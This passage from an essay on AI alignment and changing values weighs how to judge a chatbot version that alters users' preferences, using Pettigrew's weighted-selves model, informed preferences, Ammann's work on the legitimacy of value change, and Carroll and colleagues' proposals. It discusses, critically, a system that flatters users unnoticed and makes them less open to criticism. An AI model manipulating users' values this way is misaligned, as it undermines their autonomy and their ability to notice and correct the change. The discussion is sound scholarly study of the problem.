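Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), keeps to people's own values and asks how to combine them over time. He proposes that a person should choose by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. If users' original standards get weight w and their changed standards get the rest, version B scores

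4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w,

while version A scores 7 whatever the weight. B is better if w is below 0.4. The calculation treats a point on the original scale as worth the same as a point on the changed one, which is itself a substantial assumption. The weights also matter a great deal. If every year of life counted equally, a system that changed a person's values after one year and kept them changed for nine would give the original values a weight of only 0.1, and B would win easily. So a rule that counts years rewards changing people early. Pettigrew doesn't require equal weights, but then someone has to choose them, and the company that profits from version B shouldn't be the one to do it.

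Informed preferences, the ones a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, don't avoid the problem for a chatbot. The relevant facts include what it is like to use each version for a month, and the only people who know that are those version B has already changed. Asking them gives the same answer as judging by the later standards. Facts that users can learn without being changed are more helpful. Before trying B, users could read that people who use it for a month become less willing to hear criticism, and decide whether they want that.

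Some recent alignment work considers how a preference changed rather than which preference is correct. In *The Value Change Problem* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that the legitimacy of a change depends on whether the person can examine it and correct course while it is happening. By this standard, a poetry course that students can question and leave is more legitimate than flattery that works because users don't notice it. Carroll and colleagues propose that every set of standards a person could come to hold must rate the system at least as highly as no system. Their test doesn't consider how the change happened, and a change could pass either test while failing the other.

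*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, negotiated and agreed on by the people affected, rather than individual preferences. We already treat human professionals somewhat like this. A good therapist may change what a client wants, and we judge the therapist by the standards of the profession as well as by the client's gratitude. Under this approach the people affected decide, but the system can influence them too. If they negotiate after years of using version B, they may agree on standards that suit version B. It would help to set the standards before release and to include people who have never used the system, though in both cases those people wouldn't know from experience what users had gained.
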